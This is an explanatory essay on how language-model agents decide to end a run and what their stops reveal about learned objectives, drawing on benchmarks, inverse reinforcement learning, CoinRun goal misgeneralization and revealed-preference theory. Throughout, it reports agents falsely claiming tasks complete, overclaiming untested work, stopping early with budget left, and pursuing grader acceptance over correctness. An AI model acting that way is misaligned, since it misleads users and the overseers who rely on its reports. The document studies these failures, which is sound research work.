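# When language-model agents declare a task finished, and what that reveals about their objectives

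## How an agent's run ends and what can be observed when it does

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. It usually also decides when to stop, and then leaves a final report, which is a message or status describing how the task went. Users act on that report, so a wrong one wastes their time or worse. The decision to stop also interests people who study the objectives of trained models, because an agent's stopping point seems to be evidence of its objective.

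*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a coding agent carries one codebase through a chain of requests. The agent has two to four hours for each request, and a program then grades the result, mostly with hidden tests. One chain follows successive releases of PDAL, an open-source library for point-cloud data. In one run of this chain, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its code return NaN ("not a number") where the documentation specifies 0. It accepted the value because the code inherited from the previous release behaved the same way, stopped with more than three hours left, and failed the step. The paper's account of the run omits the closing message, but Zeng and colleagues labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports from the benchmark. In 52% of failed steps, the agent called the step complete and named no failing check or missing requirement.

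Coding agents also make false reports outside benchmarks. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 16,118 episodes from real sessions in which a developer visibly pushed back against a coding agent. In 22.58% of them, the agent had misreported the status of its work. This figure excludes false reports that nobody noticed.

### The loop and the signals that end it

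The software around the model, called the harness, runs the model in a loop. It sends the model the instructions, a description of the available tools and the record of the run so far. The model writes a message, which may contain a tool call, a structured request for an action such as running a command or editing a file. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. The loop repeats until something causes the harness to stop.

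In each round, a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it can end its message by producing a special end-of-sequence token. Training can make the model more or less likely to produce that token. Ending a message does not by itself end the run, which closes with the message that the harness's rule treats as final. An agent that makes fifty tool calls, one per message, has ended fifty messages and is still at work, because each time the harness found a call, carried it out and returned the result.

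Most commonly, a run ends when the agent sends a message without a tool call. OpenAI's and Anthropic's toolkits for building agents both work this way. Other harnesses look for a fixed phrase in the text, or require the agent to call a dedicated tool, often named "done" or "finish". *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes an agent calling "done" wrongly in a simulated telecom task. The customer's connection had to reach at least 200 Mbps. It measured 27.5 Mbps, but the agent called "done" anyway, and the harness ended the run.

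An agent that says only "done" may mean that it has finished or that it can get no further, so some harnesses add a status field. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one such harness for blocked coding tasks in *Knowing When to Stop*. Its completion call has a field for whether the agent could verify its work, and in some experiments a second call hands the problem to a human and files a ticket. The harness also ends the run after 80 steps or after three text-only replies in a row. A single message with no tool call therefore uses up one step and the loop continues, whereas in OpenAI's toolkit it would have ended the run.

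Wang and colleagues examined how seventeen widely used agent frameworks, the libraries from which developers build harnesses, decide whether to continue the loop, and where the signal behind that decision comes from. In thirteen, the model generates the signal. MetaGPT, for example, documents a loop that runs "until the role thinks it is time to stop". Three others compute the decision from program state or a counter. The documentation of the last, CrewAI, gives a cap on iterations but no rule for normal completion, so the study left it unclassified. Many of the frameworks also set a cap as a backstop.

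Wang and colleagues picked the seventeen for coverage instead of drawing a random sample, and they relied mainly on documentation, which changes. They later read the source code of five more runtimes built into voice, home automation and coding products. All five check whether the model has made a tool call. So it is fair to say that the model normally ends its own run in the agents people use today.

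A run can end without the agent meaning to end it. In OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the task. There is a separate status for being stuck, which other parts of the program use. An agent that pauses to describe its next step can therefore be logged as having completed its work.

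Wang and colleagues also tested such rules with eight models on twelve scripted scenarios. Under a rule that returned control to the user after any message without a tool call, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent sent a message when it should have acted. Under a rule that relied on a written marker of the task's stage, 1.6% of runs ended because the model claimed completion too early, and 22.7% ended because it left out the marker. The completion rate was 13 percentage points lower under the second rule, but that setup's prompt also included extra instructions, so the rule alone may not explain the gap. Most of the early endings under the marker rule were formatting errors rather than judgments that the work was done.

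### Whether the task is done, whether the agent stopped, and what it reported

A record of a run should separate how the run ended, what the agent claimed, and whether the task succeeded, since these facts come from different sources. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates them cleanly. Its agents control a simulated two-armed robot by calling tools and writing programs. A hidden program checks the physical outcome, and the agent never sees the result. The log shows whether the agent called "done" or ran into a limit. The "done" call includes a written report and a true-or-false claim of success.

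Coding agents mostly report in free text, which is harder to score. Zeng and colleagues had a language model sort each agent's last messages into four groups: complete with no shortcoming named, a specific problem named, time given as the reason for stopping, and no final report. They did not tell it which model had written the messages or whether the step had passed. Hiding the result matters because a reader who knows that a run failed is likely to read hesitation into its summary. A second, independent round of labelling agreed with the first in 94.5% of cases.

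Whether a task is done can be hard to establish, partly because graders make mistakes. Zeng and colleagues note that annotators who reviewed a sample of SWE-bench, a widely used set of real repair tasks, flagged 61.1% of it for tests that might reject valid solutions. An agent that reports success on such a task may be right even if the grader marks it as a failure. Evidence gathered during the run can also be inconclusive. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) classes the result as "unknown", not as a failure, when a test runner crashes before reaching the code. It also distinguishes passing a named check from behaving correctly in general. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) notes that "a completion claim is not an execution receipt", and even a real test result may come from an earlier version of the code than the one the agent delivered.

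With those cautions, the combinations are few enough to list. The last two columns of the table give Lyu and colleagues' counts for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 75 attempts for each model. The models ran in different harnesses, so the columns compare each model together with its harness.

| Task done? | What ended the run | Final report | Name | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
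|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Agent stopped | Complete | Correct completion | 54 | 36 |
| Yes | Agent stopped | Not complete | Underclaim | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Nothing yet | None yet | Running on | – | – |
| Yes | Limit | None | Success, judgment unobserved | 0 | 1 |
| No | Agent stopped | Complete | False success | 3 | 13 |
| No | Agent stopped | Not complete | Honest failure; giving up, if the agent reports that the task cannot be done or that it will not go on | 14 | 14 |
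| No | Nothing yet | None yet | Work in progress | – | – |
| No | Limit | None | Failure, judgment unobserved | 3 | 11 |
| Either | Agent stopped | None | Silent stop | 0 | 0 |

A premature stop is any stop made while required work is undone and budget remains, regardless of what the agent reports. It can be a false success, an honest failure or a silent stop. The PDAL run stopped prematurely, and this would be true even if the agent had reported the NaN.

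The other term is overclaim. Lyu and colleagues use it for what the table lists as false success, but it is more useful in a narrower sense, for a report of work that the agent's log shows it did not do. An agent that writes "all tests pass" without running the tests has overclaimed, even if the code is good. An overclaim can be found by comparing the report with the log, while finding a false success requires comparing the report with the environment.

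Continuing after a task is complete also needs careful interpretation, because the environment defines completion and the agent may be unable to tell when it has been reached. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B, in one harness, ran 51 more commands on one set of repair tasks and 44 on another after its patch had first passed. An agent that has not seen the grader's verdict may have good reason to keep checking. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure to stop a "termination miss" and distinguishes it from a "step loop", in which the agent repeats earlier steps without justification, sometimes long before the task is done.

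### What a forced cut-off hides

An agent that stops on its own chooses when to do so. If the harness ends the run at a limit instead, an observer can't tell when the agent would have stopped or what it would have concluded. It might have been about to admit failure or, just as easily, to announce a success that had not happened.

Across all nine systems that Lyu and colleagues tested, 345 of 491 failed attempts ended without any claim about the outcome. Claude Sonnet 5 was the extreme case, with no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, 69 of which were ended by a budget limit. One of its five claims was a false claim of success, compared with 13 of 63 for Opus 5 in the same harness, so the rate was about one in five for each. Five claims are too few to rank the models by rate. The raw counts make Sonnet 5, the weaker model, look far more honest, but they mostly reflect how often each model reached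 the point of making a claim.

A generous step or time limit makes a run's ending more informative. Chen and colleagues set their limit at 80 steps after finding that 98.5% of runs on unblocked or quickly recovering tasks finished within it. An agent that reaches step 80 on a blocked task has had ample opportunity to stop, which is some evidence of its persistence but doesn't show whether it believed the task could be done. In Multi-step SWE, only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, so the limit explains few of the failures there.

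### Goal, reward, objective and belief

Suppose that the record is complete and the agent did choose to stop. To explain the choice one has to keep four things apart.

The *intended goal* is what the user or developer wants. In the PDAL case, that is a library that behaves as its documentation specifies. The *training reward* is the score that shaped the model before it received this task. Chen and colleagues note that for coding agents, this reward often comes from reinforcement learning that rewards patches for passing tests. Passing tests is close to the intended goal but not the same, since tests can miss a fault. The *learned objective* is what the trained model's choices promote. Training selects for behaviour that scored well, and more than one objective can produce such behaviour, so the learned objective may match the intended goal, the reward or neither. The agent's *beliefs* are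 what it takes to be true about the code, the instructions and how someone will check the result.

The stop in the PDAL run fits several combinations of objective and belief. The agent may have been trying to produce correct software and wrongly believed that inherited behaviour takes precedence over the documentation. That mistake would be understandable, because every step of the benchmark also requires earlier behaviour to keep working. Or it may have been trying to pass the grader and expected the grader to compare its output with the previous release. It could also have been trying to produce work that looked finished, in which case it may have known that the NaN was wrong. In each case, the agent stops at the same point and can write the same closing message.

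A model's beliefs about a task can change its report even when the task itself has not changed. Wang and colleagues took scripted tasks with a step still unfinished, removed the tool needed for that step and assigned the step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. They made both changes at once, so the result does not show which mattered. One plausible reading is that many of the models took "completed" to mean that nothing was left for *them* to do. If so, the reports were wrong about the task but were not attempts to pass off unfinished work as finished.

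An outside observer can usually read the intended goal in the instructions and may know something about the training reward, but cannot see the agent's learned objective or beliefs. Those two, along with what the agent expects to gain or lose by continuing, determine when it stops. Can a stop alone reveal the objective, or does it show only that some combination of objective and belief made this look like a good place to end?

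## What a decision to stop can and cannot show about an objective

A decision to stop puts only one weak constraint on the agent's objective and beliefs taken together, so it does not reveal the objective on its own.

### The stopping rule

Suppose that an agent has done some work and can either end its run or do more. If it chooses well by its own objective and beliefs, it stops when

value of stopping now ≥ expected value after more work − cost of that work.

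The right-hand side is the *continuation value*, the value the agent can expect from carrying on. For a task that either succeeds or fails, success can count as 1 and failure as 0. The value of stopping is then the agent's estimate of the chance that it has already succeeded, and the rule simplifies to stopping if more work would raise that chance by no more than the cost of the work.

The objective determines what counts as success, and the agent's beliefs supply the two chances. The objective also sets the penalty for further work, measured on the same scale as success. This penalty might reflect time, computation or the risk of breaking code that already works. The agent in the PDAL run stopped with hours left, but its objective may still have penalized continuing.

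Training can introduce a penalty of this kind. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) express it as a discount in *CaRT*, a method for teaching language models when to stop gathering information. Their formal objective multiplies the reward for an answer by γ, a number no greater than 1, for every step before the answer. Even with no separate penalty for an extra step, an agent that could use one to raise its chance of a right answer from 0.60 to 0.70 does better on this objective by stopping if γ is below about 0.86, since 0.86 × 0.70 is roughly 0.60.

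"More work" can also mean either a single next step or a longer plan. One more test may not be worth running even though a rewrite of the whole module would be, so an agent that looks one step ahead can stop where an agent with a longer plan would go on. As Liu and colleagues point out, the forecast concerns what the model would gain under its current policy, that is, with the skills it has, so a model that is poor at debugging has good reason to stop early.

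Each tool call before the stop is also a decision, and it gives the opposite inequality, that the agent expected more from continuing at that moment than from stopping. A run with fifty tool calls yields about fifty of these inequalities and one for the stop. They help less than you might expect from their number, because every result the agent reads may change its beliefs, so each inequality adds new unknowns.

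### Three agents that stop at the same point

Three hypothetical agents are at the same stage of the same coding task. Each agent's code has a 0.60 chance of being correct, and more work would raise this to 0.70. Agent A's objective is true success, and it estimates these chances correctly, but more work carries a penalty of 0.12. Agent B also estimates them correctly, but its objective is acceptance by a grader. Because the grader is lenient, more work would raise the chance of acceptance only from 0.90 to 0.92, with a penalty of 0.05. Agent C's objective is also true success, but it wrongly estimates that more work would raise its chance from 0.98 to 0.99, with a penalty of 0.03.

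For all three, the expected gain from continuing is smaller than the loss, so all three stop. If they all then report completion, each will falsely report success in 40% of such runs. We therefore can't distinguish them by where they stop or how often they falsely report success. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Agent | Values | Expected gain | Cost | As described | Costs halved | Grader tracks the truth | Beliefs corrected |
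|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True success | 0.10 | 0.12 | Stops | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| B | Acceptance by the grader | 0.02 | 0.05 | Stops | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| C | True success, with a false belief | 0.01 | 0.03 | Stops | Stops | Stops | Continues |

Halving the costs lowers A's to 0.06, which is less than its expected gain of 0.10, so A continues. B's cost falls to 0.025 and C's to 0.015, but both still exceed the gains those agents expect, so B and C still stop. If the experimenter instead installs a grader that accepts correct code and nothing else, B's chance of acceptance becomes the chance that the code is correct. More work now offers B a gain of 0.10 for a cost of 0.05, so B continues. A's and C's objectives don't depend on the grader, so their decisions don't change. Finally, the experimenter can show each agent good evidence that the true chances are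 0.60 and 0.70. This changes only C's estimates. C now expects a gain of 0.10 for a cost of 0.03, so it continues.

The tests work only under certain conditions. A continues once its cost falls by more than a sixth, B by more than 60%, and C by more than two thirds. If an experimenter cut all costs by three quarters, all three agents would continue, and the result would not show how they differ. The agent also has to know about the new grader. If someone installs it silently, B still expects leniency and stops, because the grader affects its decision only through its beliefs.

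B's objective is close to what the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls apparent-success-seeking, a tendency to try to look successful. C is simply overconfident. A developer would want to respond to them differently, for instance by improving the grader that trains B and giving C better evidence about its own work.

### Stops that involve no weighing of costs

All of this assumes that the agent compares stopping with continuing, which it may not do. Training may instead have given it a habit of sending a closing message in certain contexts, regardless of what further work would achieve. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to copy the stopping points of successful dialogues might learn to stop when a dialogue is long or the last message sounds confident, because those features often accompany having enough information. They present this as a risk of a simple training method,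 not as something they measured.

Liu and colleagues' remedy suggests a test for such a habit. In simulated medical interviews, they looked for a single question and answer that raised the success rate of the eventual diagnosis by at least 50%, then replaced it with another that left the success rate below 30%. Only the original dialogue contains what a diagnosis needs. They used these pairs of dialogues for training, but an evaluator could also use them to check an existing model. If the model stops on both, something other than the information is making it stop.

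An agent may also *satisfice*, which means stopping at the first result that is good enough without considering whether more work would be worthwhile. Suppose it accepts any solution with at least a 0.60 chance of being correct. It stops at the same point as A, B and C, and none of the changes in the table would affect when it stops or when an agent that habitually stops after forty messages does. An experimenter could tell these two agents apart by making the code visibly worse. If the chance of being correct fell to 0.30, the satisficer would keep working, while the habitual agent would still stop at its fortieth message.

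A single stop therefore has at least five possible explanations: the agent faces a large penalty for further work, cares about acceptance rather than correctness, is mistaken about the work, is following a trained habit, or has a low bar. More than one can apply at once. A satisficer's bar may concern the grader's verdict or the truth, and the satisficer may wrongly believe it has cleared that bar. Knowing that an agent satisfices is therefore not enough to identify its objective.

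### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

Researchers have studied a more general version of this problem for decades under the name *inverse reinforcement learning*. They observe behaviour and try to infer the reward function behind it, meaning the rule that assigns a score to situations or actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and searching for behaviour that earns a high score.

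Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and described the full set of reward functions that would make it so. The set is usually large, a problem they called degeneracy. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes. Ng and Russell narrowed the set by preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives the analyst an answer, but nothing in the behaviour supports the analyst's preference for wide margins.

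Language-model agents suit this kind of inference in one respect, because a researcher can restart the same model from the same point hundreds of times and count how often it stops there, which nobody can do with a person. The assumption that they behave optimally is much harder to defend, because a stop based on a bad forecast is not optimal. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which off-the-shelf language models struggled to predict their own chance of success, even in simple settings, and explored inefficiently.

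The method can still recover something about a language model's objective if the analyst already knows which difference in behaviour to examine. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a reward that penalised toxic text, then tried to reconstruct that reward from the models' outputs. The reconstructed rewards identified toxic text with accuracies of about 84% and 89%. But the researchers had paired non-toxic outputs from the tuned model with toxic outputs from the untuned one, so they had already selected the data for differences in toxicity. Even so, they report that more than one reward could fit. Someone studying why a coding agent stopped has no such hint about which difference matters.

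Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh separated two sources of this ambiguity. The first is the scale of the reward. Doubling both the value of success and the cost of work doesn't change when an agent stops, and this difference doesn't matter in practice. The second is that two rewards can lead to the same behaviour in every situation observed so far but to different behaviour elsewhere. Agents A and B, for example, behave the same way until someone lowers the costs or fixes the grader.

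### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues deliberately produced the second sort of ambiguity in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a platform video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, in which the only reward comes from a coin at the far right. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

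In training, Langosco and colleagues always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so reaching the far right, touching the coin and ending the level happened together. When they moved the coin to random places that the character could reach, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned something like "move right". Someone who had watched only the training levels would have seen successful runs end at the coin, and could easily have concluded that the agent was trying to get coins.

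The game ended these CoinRun levels, so the agent made no decision to stop of the kind that matters for coding agents. CoinRun does show that an agent's behaviour can depend on something other than the rewarded object, even when successful runs always end at that object. Coding tasks have similar coincidences. When a training run goes well, the code is correct, the tests pass and the agent then announces that it has finished.

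Success rates can also hide the difference. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent in the same way and found that it collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from being better at avoiding hazards and not getting stuck. Most of the coins were on the agent's way, so collecting them doesn't show that it was seeking coins. Similarly, an agent that usually delivers working software may have been aiming at something that usually coincides with working software.

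Langosco and colleagues' agents were much more likely to pursue the coin in new levels when just 2% of training levels broke the coincidence by placing it randomly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The amount of variety needed differs between tasks, though. In a maze with cheese as the reward, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using the top right corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

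"Move right" was only one guess, since "move to the wall" fitted the same runs. To distinguish between them, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which fits "move right". Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates how valuable each situation is, gave its highest value to positions just short of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The value estimates did not match the agent's actions, although both came from one trained system. Someone using the critic's estimates to predict where this agent would want to stop would have wrongly picked the wall.

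Langosco and colleagues also describe a way to estimate whether behaviour comes from pursuing a goal or from habit. They compare how probable a path is if it came from an agent pursuing some reward with how probable it is if it came from a "device", a policy that optimises nothing. In a small grid world, a path that led reliably to where the goal used to be had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and floundered when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.0674. The calculation was feasible because the only possible goals were the squares of the grid, whereas nobody can list all the possible objectives of a coding agent. The researchers concede that for anything larger than the grid world, a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and the computation soon becomes intractable.

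### What remains without an assumption of rationality

Moving the coin was informative because the agent was plainly competent. It avoided enemies and reached the end, so when it passed the coin, indifference was a better explanation than clumsiness. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can conclude without assuming anything about competence. They wrote about human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any decision-maker.

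"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" treats behaviour as the joint product of a reward and a *planner*, which is everything that turns the reward into actions, including good reasoning, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting policy, meaning what the agent does in each situation. The paper's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs that policy, which proves the theorem. The theorem assumes the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so collecting more behaviour cannot help identify the reward.

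Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour favours absurd explanations. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates a description of the thing in question. Any explanation that combines a planner and a reward has to generate the agent's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Several empty explanations come close to that minimum. For an agent that stops at a certain point, one is that its reward is zero everywhere and its planner just makes it stop there. Another is that it greedily maximises a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does. A third is that it greedily minimises a reward that penalises exactly what it does.

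The same reversal works on sensible explanations. An agent that wants correct code and chooses well behaves identically, in every situation, to one that wants faulty code and always picks the worst available way of getting it. Their descriptions are about equally complex, so simplicity is no reason to prefer either explanation.

These results assume that the programming language used to measure complexity is a reasonable one, because a contrived language could give the sensible explanation the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person is more complex than the empty ones, based on the intricacy of human biases. Whether this is also true of a coding agent is an open question. The first theorem and the mirror images do not rely on this conjecture or on any other assumption about the agent, so they apply to language models without adjustment.

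People nevertheless judge each other's aims all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. The tests in the table of the three agents also rely on such an assumption, that each agent maximises its objective given its beliefs. Without it, an agent that values the grader's acceptance could have a peculiar planner that makes it respond exactly as A does when the work takes less effort.

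Besides observing a model's behaviour, developers know what its training rewarded and can inspect the network. The theorem doesn't rule out using this evidence, so it doesn't show that objectives are unknowable. But the training reward alone doesn't establish what objective the model learned. In CoinRun, an agent known to be rewarded for reaching the coin learned to run to the right instead.

### Recovering costs from stops in several environments

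If we assume an agent is rational, its decisions to stop can reveal something about what it cares about. The theory comes from economics. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, worked out which patterns of apparent mistakes are consistent with a person who weighs the cost of information against its benefits. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply Caplin and Dean's conditions to the decision to stop.

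In their model, some fact is fixed from the start, such as whether a patch is correct, and the agent knows the initial probability of each possibility. It receives noisy observations one at a time, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and incurs a cost for each further observation. Eventually it stops and takes a final action, such as declaring the patch correct, which has a *stopping cost* that depends on the fact. The analyst knows the initial probabilities and how often, over many runs, the agent takes each final action under each possibility. The analyst does not need to know what the agent observed or when it stopped.

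One set of inequalities checks that the agent would not have done better by replacing every use of one final action with another. The counts that Lyu and colleagues published for their simulated robot tasks illustrate this. Let *f* be the agent's loss from claiming completion when the task is not done, and *u* its loss from reporting an incomplete task when it is done. Correct reports carry no loss. GPT-6 Astra made 54 true claims of completion and 3 false ones. Had it reported all 57 as incomplete, it would have saved 3*f* and lost 54*u*, so its claims make sense only if *f* is at most 18 times *u*. It also reported 15 attempts as incomplete, one of them wrongly. Claiming completion on all 15 would have saved *u* and lost 14*f*, so these reports make sense only if *f* is at least a fourteenth of *u*.

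Claude Opus 5 made 36 true claims and 13 false ones, so its *f* can be at most about 2.8 times its *u*. Its 14 reports of failure were all correct, so they set no lower limit above zero on that ratio. The ranges for Opus 5 and Astra overlap widely, and both include the case where the two errors are equally bad. Opus 5 claimed completion in 13 of the 27 failed attempts on which it reported, against 3 of 17 for Astra. It may have had poorer evidence about whether it had succeeded, so this difference doesn't establish that it gives less weight to avoiding false claims. The counts are small, pool different tasks and leave out runs that hit a limit, but more data with the same proportions would not remove the overlap.

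To learn more, the analyst has to watch the same agent in at least two environments with different stopping costs. An optimal agent's behaviour in the first environment must cost it no more there than its behaviour from the second would have, and the reverse must hold in the second. Write G₁₂ for the expected stopping cost if the agent behaves as it did in environment 1 but faces the costs of environment 2, and C₁ for what it spent on observations in environment 1. Then

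G₁₁ + C₁ ≤ G₂₁ + C₂ and G₂₂ + C₂ ≤ G₁₂ + C₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives G₁₁ + G₂₂ ≤ G₂₁ + G₁₂. The penalties for making observations cancel, so the analyst doesn't have to measure them. The theorem requires the penalty per observation and the reliability of observations to be the same in both environments so that these terms cancel.

Suppose an agent falsely claims success in 16% of runs in the first environment and 4% in the second, and wrongly reports failure in 6% of runs in the first and 12% in the second. If its objective penalizes a wrong report of failure equally in both environments, we can conclude from the inequality only that the objective penalizes a false claim of success at least as much in the second environment as in the first.

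Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy prove that conditions of this kind are necessary and sufficient for the agent's behaviour to count as optimal in a restricted sense. In each environment, the agent's strategy must be at least as good as the strategies it used in the others, but not necessarily as good as every strategy it could have used. Even with unlimited data, the analyst recovers a set of possible costs rather than a single answer, and adding environments makes the set smaller. The analyst also has to exclude costs that are the same whatever the agent reports, because they satisfy every inequality trivially, much as a reward of zero fits every behaviour.

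To apply the model to language-model agents, we can use benchmarks with hidden graders to determine whether a task is finished, and repeated runs to estimate how often an agent declares it finished. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy give error bounds for finite samples, so the number of runs isn't the main difficulty.

Changing the stopping costs is difficult. An experimenter can write in the prompt that a false claim of completion will take a hospital's booking system offline, but this makes a false claim worse for the agent only if it believes the prompt and its objective gives weight to such consequences. If the behaviour does not change, the agent may be indifferent to the consequence, may doubt that it is real, or may be stopping out of habit. A stern prompt could also change how the model interprets its test results, in which case its observations would no longer be equally reliable in both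 environments.

It is also doubtful that language-model agents reason as optimal Bayesians, because language models predict their own success poorly. The theorem extends to agents that fall short of the optimum by some amount ε, so it can allow for some satisficing. But the larger the ε an analyst allows, the more cost functions will fit the agent's behavior.

Another mismatch is that the model assumes the patch is correct or faulty before the agent looks at it. A coding agent that writes its own patch makes it correct or faulty as it works, and it may work more carefully where mistakes have worse consequences. The check on final reports, as in the robot example, still works because it concerns only what the agent says about the state it ends in. The comparison across environments doesn't work for such an agent, though it suits one that reviews somebody else's patch and decides when it has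 seen enough.

Even with such a reviewer, the analyst has to decide which facts the stopping costs may depend on. If the grader accepts every correct patch and rejects every faulty one, the analyst cannot tell from any amount of data whether the agent's objective penalizes approving faulty code or being overruled. The same problem arises when a game always places the coin at the end of the level, because an agent seeking the coin and one seeking the end behave alike. To distinguish the two objectives, the analyst needs faulty patches that the grader will accept or correct patches that it will reject, and the agent must be able to tell in advance that the grader will get them wrong.

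## Stopping while work and time remain

Benchmarks usually record how agents behave under one fixed set of costs and one grader, so they don't include the tests that would distinguish agents A, B and C. Their results can still make some explanations of a stop less likely, especially when the agent stops with required work undone and an hour left.

### What makes a stop premature

A stop is premature if the agent leaves required work undone while it still has budget. The budget includes every limit on the run, whether on time, steps, tokens or money, so an agent with an hour left but no tokens left has run out of budget. The remaining budget must also be enough for useful work, so the definition needs a threshold, such as the five minutes that Zeng and colleagues used.

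This definition does not depend on why the agent stopped. The agent may lack the skill to fix what remains, or it may have misread the instruction and finished a different task from the one the user set. Both stops are premature because a requirement is still unmet. If the same model has passed the same task in another run, lack of skill is a less likely explanation, although the passing run may have been lucky. If the agent correctly states the requirement in its messages and acknowledges that its work does not meet it, the agent has not misread the requirement.

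A low score does not show that an agent stopped early. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on live websites and gave partial credit for "key nodes", the steps that every route to the goal must pass through. Its best agent, built on a GPT-4 model, earned 48.8% of this credit but completed only 23.1% of the tasks. It could have missed the other nodes by stopping too soon or by going astray until a limit ended the run. The paper also found that, without human-marked key nodes to refer to, even the advanced models of the time judged their own progress inaccurately, which made them perform worse. An agent that judges its progress poorly will sometimes stop early because it mistakes an unfinished task for a finished one.

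In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 studies and identified 36 kinds of failure, including "Stopping Too Early", which they thought could occur both while an agent plans and while it acts.

### How failed steps end in Multi-step SWE

The most detailed figures come from the benchmark that contains the PDAL run. Zeng and colleagues built 69 chains of requests with 574 steps in all, and nine models attempted every chain four times, for a total of 20,664 graded steps. Each model ran at the highest reasoning effort its harness supported, so a low effort setting can't explain the early stops. A timer in the workspace showed the agent how much time it had left.

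Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, passed 56.8% of its steps but completed only 18.5% of its chains. Grok 4.7, the weakest, passed 13.9% of its steps and completed 1.4% of its chains. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Some of that gap must come from the difficulty of particular chains, but when an agent stops with a fault still in the code, later steps that build on that code can fail too. One fault may therefore be counted as several failed steps.

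Zeng and colleagues sorted the agents' last messages on failed steps as follows.

| Last messages on a failed step | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Step complete, no shortcoming named | 52% |
| A specific failing check, missing feature or other unresolved problem | 26% |
| Time budget given as the reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

For six of the nine models, the median failed step used 24% to 37% of its time, leaving 77 to 93 minutes unused. But Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro ran out of time in 39% and 24% of their failed steps, respectively. Runs that hit the time limit probably make up part of the 19% without a report.

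The agents in the 26% knew of a specific problem and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left, so we can't say they simply thought the work was finished. They may have thought the problem was beyond them, outside what the instruction asked for, or not worth more effort.

Models differed widely in how often they admitted such gaps. Opus 5.5 named one in 68% of its failed steps and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model did so in more than 37%. Yet both models also stopped with time left, so an agent can be fairly candid about unfinished work without being persistent. Opus 5.5's figure may be inflated because Zeng and colleagues used the same model to label the reports. Even without names, it might have recognised its own style and labelled those reports more generously.

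A report that mentions no shortcoming is weak evidence that the step succeeded. Agents wrote such reports on 73% of the steps they passed, but 57% of the steps with such reports failed, compared with 65% of all steps. The reports were more reliable for some models than for others. Of the steps that Opus 5.5 called complete, 26% failed, compared with 43% of its steps overall. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 82% and 86%, so its reports of completion carried almost no information.

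### Whether failing agents gave the work less time

When a model failed a step, it had typically spent about as long on it as when it passed. Zeng and colleagues compared the lengths of failed and successful sessions for each combination of model and step that had produced both, and found a median ratio of 1.05.

Unused time is therefore normal and isn't by itself a sign of failure. On steps after the first, agents worked for a median of 45 minutes out of at least two hours. Passing and failing agents may both stop after 45 minutes, though only the passing ones are right to stop then.

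The comparison covers only steps that the model sometimes passed, so the model had at least some ability to do them, and could do them in roughly the time that the failing runs used. It leaves out the steps that a model always failed, and there must be many of those, since no model solved 38 of the 69 chains.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agents stop because they judge the work complete, not because they run out of time. But a habit of stopping after a customary amount of work would produce the same ratio. Zeng and colleagues also caution that they can't tell from their runs whether a larger budget would help, because failing agents seldom used the budget they had. A more direct test would be to refuse an agent's first attempt to stop and see whether it spends the remaining 80 minutes fixing the fault.

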